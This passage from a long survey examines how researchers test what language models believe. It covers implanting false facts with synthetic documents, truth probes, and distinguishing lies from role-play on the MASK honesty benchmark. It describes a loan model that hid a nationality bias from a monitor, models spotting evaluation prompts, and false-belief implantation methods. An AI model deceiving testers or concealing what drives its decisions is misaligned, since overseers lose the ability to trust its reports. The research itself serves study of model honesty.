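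Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of implanting each fact. They put it in a persuasive system prompt, edited the model's weights directly, and trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. They mixed these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the model used the fact in other reasoning, whether it held on to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact as true.

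For the first test, the researchers asked questions whose answers should depend on the false fact, rather than asking about the fact itself. If a model believes that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), this should affect what it says about safety rules in commercial kitchens and its rough estimate of a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents usually reasoned from the false fact, except where it was absurd. Editing the weights directly worked badly throughout.

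Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had learned a false fact either from a prompt or from training on documents. In one test, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns and pointed out contradictions. The prompted models often gave the fact up, while most of the trained models kept it and some tried to persuade the second model. Letting a trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

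These results show why neutral questions are not enough. Slocum and colleagues also simply told the original model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They also found that training on varied documents worked no better than training on paraphrases of one text when judged by direct questions, but much better when judged by tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. A tester who asked only MASK's direct question would probably have credited the pretending model and the paraphrase-trained model with the same belief as the model trained on varied documents.

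Resistance to challenge is harder to interpret. Grace Helton holds that a genuine belief must respond to strong evidence, which suggests that a model that never gave way would be suspect too. A prompted model that changes its answer after hearing a good argument may have believed the fact until then. Comparing models' resistance is most informative when the challenge contains no new evidence, such as an instruction to answer according to what the model actually believes. But even that instruction tells the model that it learned something false, which is a reason to doubt.

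### Which facts took hold

Training on documents worked best for plausible facts. Training on absurd ones often changed the model's direct answers, but the change was fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as the error when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text containing it. This is close to Schwitzgebel's in-between state of belief.

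The results for the facts about recent events need some caution, because the original model already favoured many of the false versions. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the natural guess was that they had not happened.

How strongly the model came to believe a fact depended on how probable the fact was under the original model. The probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. The original model's rating of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted this variation less well.

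Self-reports can also wrongly suggest that a model disbelieves an implanted fact. When Slocum and colleagues told an early version of a trained model that it had learned something false and asked what this might be, it sometimes named the implanted fact. But models named that fact about as often when asked which *true* thing they had recently learned. They were simply prone to bring up the subject, and the later versions, trained with the ordinary web pages and a special marker before each document, largely stopped mentioning it.

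The activations gave mixed evidence. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The same was true for prompted models, although they abandoned the claims when challenged. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for those about recent events or for three of the five that contradicted minor news stories. Such a difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect traces of this.

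*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept as true whatever facts its system prompt lists. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still gave up the resulting beliefs under push-back more easily than beliefs instilled by training on documents. Tests of this kind are also useful for model organisms, since researchers need to know whether an organism holds the belief it is supposed to hide.

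### Evidence from action

Actions can reveal a belief that a model never states. In another of their tests, Slocum and colleagues gave models tools and practical jobs, such as writing the code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. A model that sets the oven to 450°F shows what temperature it believes is normal. Similarly, the model that used feminine forms in its French translation showed that it took the user to be female, even though it denied knowing the user's gender.

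But the prompted models also acted on the false facts at a high rate, and then often abandoned them when challenged. An action shows which proposition the model is working from, but not whether the model believes it or was told to use it. Similarly, when an engineer designs a bridge using a client's mistaken soil report, the drawings don't reveal that she thinks the report is wrong. Actions are most convincing as evidence of belief when the model has not been told to go along with a falsehood and gains nothing by doing so.

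In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared what models say about their decisions with the decisions themselves. They asked four models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, that each scored low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, these were efficacy, adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), safety and durability. Neither option was ever better on all four attributes. After each choice, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

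Freedman and Toni then worked out from 400 such problems how much weight each attribute carried. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A, their formula is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄,

where each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, from −2 to 2, and each *β* is the weight of that attribute. The attribute that "drove" a choice is the one whose weight times difference did most to favour the predicted option. Suppose that safety has a weight of 1.5 and efficacy a weight of 1, and that drug A is two levels better on efficacy but one level worse on safety. Efficacy adds 2 and safety subtracts 1.5, so the formula predicts A, and efficacy is the driver.

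On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute that a model named matched the driver only 61% of the time. The models' choices were therefore regular enough to predict, which is much of what belief requires on an interpretationist view, but the models did not report their own priorities reliably. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, when Freedman and Toni included one, so they were not naming attributes at random.

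The 61% includes choices that the formula predicted wrongly. In those cases, the formula's driver is an attribute on which the model's actual choice was worse, and a model is unlikely to give that as its reason. If no model ever did, the stated reason and the driver matched in about 76% of the correctly predicted choices. But the chosen drug was usually better on only one or two attributes, so a model that picked one of these at random would often have matched the driver. And in the example above, a model that answered "safety" might be expressing its general priorities, which give safety the larger weight.

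A false account of one's reasons isn't necessarily a lie. To lie about why it chose drug A, a model would have to believe that it chose the drug for its efficacy but say that it chose it for its safety. Nothing in these results suggests that the models had any belief about their reasons before they were asked. They may have looked at the two options and made up a sensible reason, much as people who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act gave a reason for supporting it.

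### Chain of thought

Written reasoning can provide the clearest evidence. When a model writes that it knows the answer and will deny it, Smith and colleagues accept that there is usually little doubt about how to label the response that follows. Some doubt can remain if the whole exchange reads like fiction. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning, which is one reason Ren and colleagues based MASK on answers alone.

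Researchers can conclude much less from reasoning that contains no sign of a lie. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deceptions they know of in language models depended on written reasoning, and that models are much less capable without it. A model that sustained an elaborate false story would probably have left some trace in its reasoning. But a lie about a familiar fact needs no planning. A model can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question without writing anything first, and most of MASK's cases involve similarly simple facts. Future models may also be able to do more reasoning without words, or to write it in a form that people can't read.

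A model's reasoning can also leave out what drove its answer. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications in two steps. One copy summarised the application, and another made the decision from that summary. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, so nationality affected the decision even though the summary didn't mention it.

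Smith and colleagues think this model is more likely to have picked up a habit of describing things more harshly than to have planned to fool anyone. If so, the summaries were misleading, but the model may have had no belief about its own bias that they could contradict.

More reasoning seems to bring a model's stated reasons closer to its choices, at least for some models. In Freedman and Toni's study, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B made choices about drugs, public policies and software. On all three subjects, they named the attribute driving their choices more often with reasoning switched on. GPT-5-nano's match rate on policies, for example, rose from 55% to 75%. Ministral-3-14B's match rate fell on all three subjects when reasoning was switched on. Its choices also became harder to predict, so the formula may have misidentified the driving attribute more often.

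Long reasoning can make a belief look firmer than it is. Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on some of their false facts. It sometimes considered both sides, and in one case it acknowledged that bakers commonly recommend 350°F before settling on 450°F. But once a model had reached a first conclusion, true or false, it rarely changed its mind afterward. If chance influences that first conclusion, the model may then argue at length for an answer it could as easily have rejected. A tester can check by regenerating the reasoning from the start and seeing whether the model argues just as confidently for the other answer.

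## Can a model's beliefs be read from its internal activations?

A lying model can keep up the lie in everything it writes, so researchers have also tried to read its beliefs from its activations. They usually use a truth probe, which learns to tell true sentences from false ones by the activations the sentences produce. Such probes often work well on sentences like those in their training data, but it is much harder to show that they detect belief.

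### How a truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers need sentences they can confidently label true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each sentence through the language model and record its activations at one layer, one of the successive stages of computation. They usually use the activations at the end of the sentence, because the model processes text from left to right and the activations for earlier words can't reflect later ones. The probe receives these numbers as its only input and has no access to the sentence itself.

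A common choice of probe is logistic regression. Let *h* be the list of activations, *w* a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* a constant. The probe estimates the probability that the sentence is true as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *w*·*h* means that we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results.

Real models have thousands of activations per token at each layer, but suppose there are only three, with values 2, −1 and 0.5. If the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and the constant is 0.1, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, and *p* is about 0.77. The penalty is −ln(0.77), or about 0.26, if the sentence is true, and −ln(0.23), or about 1.5, if it is false. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimize the average penalty over all the sentences.

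The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, often called a truth direction, and a sentence's score depends only on how far its activations lie along that direction. In work first published in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a truth direction by an even simpler method, subtracting the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones.

Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. They report either its accuracy or its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

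A probe might learn to judge truth on its own, using the model only as a source of information about the words. Bao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe then had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes must therefore detect something the model learned in training.

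### The trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential early test in 2023. They wrote or collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, then trained probes on five subjects at a time and tested them on the sixth, where they generally worked. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and found accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on subject and layer.

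Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to some of the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed their labels. At the model's last layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 83% to 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A probe whose outputs didn't change at all when "not" was added would have scored about 17%, so the negation seems to have changed these probes' outputs for only some sentences. Training new probes on the original facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%, depending on the layer.

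Bao and colleagues suspected that the problem was in the models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in increasingly capable models. The probes failed on every topic with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six with the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. The kind of probe made little difference with the stronger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder on three topics.

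This is good evidence that early models lacked a consistent internal representation of truth and that some later ones have something closer to it. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success. A probe can also get a high AUROC while giving every sentence containing "not" too low a score, as long as the true ones score higher than the false ones. Even a capable model may not have a single truth direction that works for every subject. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites research by Ying and colleagues suggesting that some truth directions work across many subjects while others work only within one.

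### Finding beliefs without labels

Training a probe on labeled statements requires people to already know which statements are true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the idea that if a model represents a statement as true, it should represent the statement's negation as false.

The researcher collects pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, without recording which is true. A probe gives each one a probability, *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻), and training tries to minimise the average of

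(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The probe could minimise this term by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
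|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows show why a CCS probe can't measure how confident a model is. Even if the model only slightly favours a statement, the probe can reduce its loss by outputting 0.99. At best it shows which of the two statements the model accepts.

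Burns and colleagues reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, slightly better than the models' own answers. If the probe detects belief, this suggests the models sometimes represented one answer as true and gave another. However, accuracy was only 62% on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both parts of the loss almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but that didn't work here. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better adjustment probably exists.

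### Other things a probe might detect

Their deeper objection is that even a probe that handles negation perfectly may learn some property that goes with truth in its training sentences, such as being both true and widely believed. Similarly, a classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields and camels in deserts may learn to recognise grass and sand. Researchers can't easily separate truth from being both true and widely believed, because most sentences they can label true without dispute are also widely believed.

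CCS doesn't use truth labels, but its probe could still track a property other than truth. The probabilities of any proposition and its negation add up to 1. This also holds for the proposition that a statement is both true and widely believed, so a probe for that property could be perfectly consistent.

Even an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by listening to his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe might likewise extract accurate information that the model never uses, so Herrmann and Levinstein later included use by the model among their standards for belief.

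Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes on answers to questions detect the probability the model assigns to each answer, rather than whether the answer is true. A model can word the same answer in many ways, so they add up the probabilities of all the texts that give it and call the total the answer's basin mass. On their account, the probe appears to detect truth because capable models usually assign higher probability to correct answers.

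Researchers trained one kind of probe to pick correct answers on questions where the model strongly favoured the correct answer, and another kind on questions where it strongly favoured a wrong one. The labels were accurate in both sets. On new questions, the first kind did better than choosing the answer whose wording the model found most probable, and the second kind did worse. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets. The second kind seems to have learned to treat improbable answers as correct.

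Yu and colleagues trained another set of probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer the model rated as more probable. On a set of science questions, these probes still picked the correct answer 78% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B.

A probe that tracks the answer a model is most likely to give may still detect belief when the model has no reason to answer falsely, because that answer is then a reasonable guess at what the model believes. When a model lies, it believes one answer but is more likely to give another. If Yu and colleagues are right, a probe would tend to mark the lie as true. They didn't test lying models, so this is a prediction, but it bears directly on probes trained to detect lies.

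### Statements the model knows nothing about

A probe with only two possible outputs also cannot indicate that the model has no belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model could have learned anything about them.

Using a two-way probe means assuming that a model's training support for a statement and for its negation add up to 1, so weak support for one counts as strong support for the other. But if a model has never encountered Staakess, its training gives almost no support to a statement about Staakess or to that statement's negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore count a statement as true for a model only if its support passes a threshold, as false only if its negation's support does, and as neither if both fall short.

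The researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Probes trained only to separate true statements from false ones often classified invented statements as one or the other with high confidence, even after the researchers added a procedure that let the probes abstain. Probes trained on all three classes (true, false and invented) did much better. The directions they found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, although they would be if a single scale ran from one to the other.

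The most accurate of these probes, which examined every word instead of only the last, also worked best on subjects outside its training data. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted a model's activations along this probe's "true" direction, the probability of a sentence's correct ending changed more than the probability of a random ending. This is some evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

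A three-way probe is the closest equivalent in activations to a survey question that offers "don't know" as an answer. But invented names are unfamiliar to the model, and a probe could learn to detect that unfamiliarity instead of ignorance. Harder cases of ignorance contain nothing unfamiliar. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all ordinary dates that it had seen many times. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more natural examples are needed to check that their invented statements capture how models represent what they don't know.

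### Are the states behind an answer stable?

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, studied how easily models give up true statements. They asked 21 models whether statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after placing 100 other statements in the prompt. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others were about invented things.

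Invented statements disrupted the models' earlier judgments more than fictional ones did. They caused the median model to stop accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted (51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers had built the invented names). For statements from fiction, the median was 27%. The models tended to stop accepting obscure or ambiguous statements, such as the claim that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

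When Dies and colleagues ran a version of the test with probes, fewer than 8% of true statements changed status. They retrained the probe with the extra statements labelled as true but didn't give the models those statements before the tested ones, so the activations for the tested statements stayed the same. The low figure shows that true statements form a distinct group in the activations, but not whether a belief would survive the prompt that changed the answers.

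Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, did measure how activations change with the question. They put 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 models, then varied the wording, format, surrounding text and language. Each time, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began its answer. They removed any shift that affected all questions alike, such as the general effect of switching language, and measured how far each question's state had still moved. If *d* is this distance divided by the typical distance between two questions of the same type, their stability score is essentially

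1 ÷ (1 + *d*).

A score of 0.5 means that changing the form of a question moved the model's internal state as far as switching to a different question of the same type. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, which indicates less stability.

Stability varied widely even among questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, and it helped predict which ones the model would still answer correctly in a different form. When Shi and colleagues presented these questions in a form they had not used to calculate stability, the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B got 84% of the more stable ones right and 66% of the less stable ones. The states also affected the answers. Replacing the state in one of the model's later layers with the state from the original question restored the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% for a state from a different question of the same type.

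More accurate models did not always have more stable states. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate than the 14-billion-weight version (81% versus 78%), but its states were less stable (0.48 versus 0.55). Gemma 3 1B answered 2% of the mathematical questions correctly, yet its states on them were more stable than those of the larger Qwen model, which answered 76% correctly.

Activations may also reduce how often testers need to repeat questions. Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict, before a model answered, how likely two of its answers to a question were to agree. Given two new questions, the probes identified the one with more consistent answers between 63% and 78% of the time, depending on the model and task.

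### When the reading reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind present evidence that context can change what a probe reads. They studied Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and others were about the content of a particular conversation.

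They presented each question twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a logistic regression on the general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

Their first test was a short exchange in which the user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, one of which places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. By the end of the exchange, the probe now scored non-factual answers to new questions as more factual than the factual ones. It had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which in ordinary conversation is usually the factual one.

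Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the same questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, always labelling the factual answer as factual. This probe had to find something that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed. They used it for the main experiments and summarised its readings with a margin score,

margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)].

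Here *φ* is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the non-factual one, and the sum runs over all the questions. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones overall.

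They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. By the end of the consciousness conversation, for example, the probe scored "yes" as the more factual answer to whether the model has subjective experiences.

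Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows the percentage that agreed with the researchers' labels.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

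The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one about a model's experiences. Whether a model has experiences is disputed, so the label "non-factual" is questionable in that case.

A conversation about consciousness had a similar effect when Gemma produced it itself instead of reading someone else's words. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Stories moved the readings far less than conversations did. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings on that subject hardly changed. The readings shifted somewhat more with a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

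The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change. CCS was no more reliable than the supervised probe. After the conversations, its accuracy on the topics discussed was often at or below chance, and it sometimes also failed on general facts.

### Did the belief change, or did the probe stop measuring it?

One interpretation is that Gemma's beliefs changed. The probe still worked on general facts in the same conversation, so its truth direction had not become useless. Gemma's answers also changed along with its activations. If the believer is the character in one conversation, we should expect its beliefs to last only as long as the character does.

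The other interpretation is that the probe measures something that usually coincides with belief, such as which answer fits the current speaker. A chatbot that praises chakras still agrees with everyone else that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the probe would appear accurate on general facts and fail only where the role and the facts diverge. Training on opposite day taught the probe to ignore one kind of divergence, but there may be others. That training also counts against the simplest version of Yu and colleagues' explanation, that the probe just detects the more probable answer. Gemma gave the factual answer to only 12% of general questions on opposite day, so such a probe could not have fitted those examples.

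Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a fundamental change in what the model knows or believes. The argument between two copies of the model supports this view, since people don't usually change their minds every time someone else speaks. They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says it has been an evaluation and asks for a review, and the model criticises its earlier claims. The readings then moved substantially, but not completely, back towards the facts. This is weaker evidence for role-play, because a sincere believer might also reconsider after such an announcement.

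A much milder change, such as a user's reply, can also shift a probe's readings. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe after the user replied. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered incorrectly both at first and when asked again, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.38. The estimate also rose when the model adopted a correct answer supplied by the user, and it fell when the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct one. Tran concludes that the probe followed whichever answer the model kept. The result held up clearly only for Qwen2.5 7B, with some support from Llama 3 8B.

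A truth probe's score shouldn't rise when a wrong answer stays wrong, but a belief probe's score might, because people can become surer of something by repeating it. Tran also asked the model to judge whether its own answer was true. On the same questions, the probability the model gave to "true" rose by only 0.012, which makes it less likely that the model had become more convinced.

To tell a changed belief from a misleading probe, researchers could first train a new probe on uncontested facts within the changed context. If the new probe also labels true claims about the disputed topic as false and false ones as true, the reversal was not merely due to the old probe being out of date. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained new probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* for models whose weights they had changed by training, because training can rotate the truth direction.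 They also checked whether the models defended a false claim when challenged and used it in further reasoning.

They compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure, such as Darwin. The second, a more thorough method, used a written description of a character's outlook and then the character's own reflections. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. In the table, a probe shift of 0 means that training did not move false claims, and a shift of 1 means that it moved them from the typical position of a false sentence to that of a true one.

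| Training | Probe shift | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe results match the models' behaviour for the first and third kinds of training. Models trained on answers in character spoke fluently as Darwin but seldom stood by his mistakes, while the misaligned models often stood by false claims and reasoned from them. Thorough character training is harder to interpret, because those models defended their claims at least as often as the misaligned ones, but their probe shift was less than half as large. Within the first group, a claim's probe score only modestly predicted whether the model would defend it.

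Sturgeon and colleagues also found that telling a model to play a historical figure changed its truth readings very little, whereas Lampinen and colleagues found that replayed conversations reversed such readings. The models and methods differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They may differ because an instruction to play Darwin, like a request for a story, makes the pretence obvious, while the replayed conversations present the strange claims as the model's own.

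Researchers could also alter the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's reasoning about the topic changes. Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar with a different direction, which normally pushes Gemma towards answering "yes". It had the opposite effect after the chakras conversation but roughly its usual effect after the consciousness conversation. They note that this doesn't test the direction behind their main results.

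A practical task might separate the two interpretations more directly. Suppose a chatbot has insisted for an hour that chakras can heal any injury, and the user asks it to write a first-aid plan for a hiking club. If the plan for a broken leg is a splint and a call for help, but the probe still scores the claim about chakras as true, the probe is probably detecting the role the model is playing. If the plan relies on chakras, and the model defends it when the user objects, it is more plausible that the model's belief has changed.

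## When context changes a model's answer, has it lied or changed its mind?

Suppose a chatbot tells most people who ask that a certain used car has a faulty gearbox, but on a dealer's website it tells a customer that the gearbox is fine. It may be lying because the dealer's system prompt includes an instruction to sell the car. It may have changed its mind because the prompt includes a notice that the manufacturer has fixed the fault. It may think the conversation is a training exercise and be playing a salesman. Or it may know nothing about this gearbox and have made up both answers.

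The customer reads the same sentence in every case, but a tester can try to tell the explanations apart by removing the pressure, telling the model to stop pretending, or giving it a task that depends on the answer.

| Explanation | The pressure ends | The tester says to stop pretending | The model has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | It returns to its first answer, unless it has a reason to keep up the lie | It may confess or keep up the lie | It acts on its first answer if it expects nobody to notice |
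| Revised belief | It keeps the new answer | It keeps the new answer, since it was not pretending | It acts on the new answer |
| Role-play | It keeps the new answer while the scene lasts | It returns to its first answer | It acts on the new answer inside the scene and on the first answer outside it |
| No belief | Its answer may go either way | Its answer may go either way | Its action may fit either answer |

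In the example, the dealer could cancel the instruction to sell and then ask the chatbot to plan the month's repairs. If the chatbot had lied, it would probably book the car in for a new gearbox.

The tester has to remove the pressure without removing the evidence. A new chat, such as the one MASK uses for its neutral questions, removes both the instruction to sell and the manufacturer's notice, so a model that had sincerely changed its mind would go back to its first answer, just as a liar would.

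These predictions are only tendencies. Someone with a weak but sincere belief may drop it when accused of pretending, and a determined liar may act as if the lie were true.

### Telling a model to stop role-playing

Smith and colleagues tried the second of these tests on the MASK benchmark, whose prompts give models a reason to say something false. They first asked several Google models whether each MASK system prompt was likely to appear in real use. For comparison, they asked the same about system prompts written by real developers. Every model except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones.

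The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written each prompt. For MASK's prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer, but it seldom did so for the real prompts.

They then let Gemini reply to the MASK prompts, told it that it could stop role-playing, and asked it to describe itself. It almost always dropped the character and said it was Gemini, as we would expect if it had been role-playing. But they didn't ask whether its earlier statement was true, and a liar might also give his real name once told he could stop pretending. A model that recognises a test may still try to deceive the tester.

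A model can also withdraw a character's false claims while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on answers in the voice of figures such as Darwin. The models seldom defended the figure's mistakes, but they defended 65% of the claims that the figure would have believed and that are still true today. They often withdrew false claims in character, so a tester who checked only whether the model still sounded like Darwin would have missed the change.

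The models that received more thorough character training usually defended the figure's mistakes. On Llama 3.3 70B, they also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. They were behaving as a sincere believer from that era would, so it is doubtful that "role-play" still describes them.

### Telling Gemini that it is Qwen

Gemini was much harder to talk out of an assigned identity. Smith and colleagues gave it short, ordinary system prompts saying it was Qwen, a rival model, and it kept calling itself Qwen when questioned. It went back to calling itself Gemini only after extensive questioning and convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like those used to get around a model's safety training. Smith and colleagues conclude that the system prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken, not lying, when it said it was Qwen.

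Another explanation is that Gemini was obeying its system prompt, as its training encourages. In that case, it may have known all along that it was Gemini and given an answer it knew was false. Whether the transcript shows a lie or a change of mind depends on which explanation is right.

Smith and colleagues rejected this explanation. When they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, it resumed its own identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. It also held less firmly to obviously fictional characters and to implausible ones, such as political figures. They argue that a merely obedient model would have kept up all these identities equally well.

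This argument is weaker than it looks. An instruction to pretend normally lasts until someone ends the pretence, so an obedient model would stop when told to. A system prompt that only says "you are Qwen" gives the user no pretence to end, and one of the prompts told the model how to answer a user who asked about its background. Obedience could also explain the other characters. A company that puts its brand on a chatbot usually wants it to keep the name, whereas someone who asks for a wizard usually wants a game the user can leave.

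The models' plausibility ratings don't settle the matter either, because a plausible prompt is easier both to believe and to take as a serious instruction. All four models that Smith and colleagues tested rated the Qwen prompts far more plausible than MASK's, perhaps because they took "you" to mean any AI assistant. When the question stressed that "you" meant the particular model being asked, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash still usually rated the Qwen prompts plausible.

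With no system prompt, Smith and colleagues could not easily get Gemini to act as Qwen. This could mean that Gemini trusts system prompts more than it trusts users, or that it obeys them more. The evidence is largely anecdotal, and the researchers don't report how often Gemini kept its new identity.

### Does a new identity affect other judgements?

If a model believes it is someone else, that belief should affect more than the name it gives. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji tested this with a word-association task in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). They gave a model a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and asked it to write the name of one of two AI models after each word.

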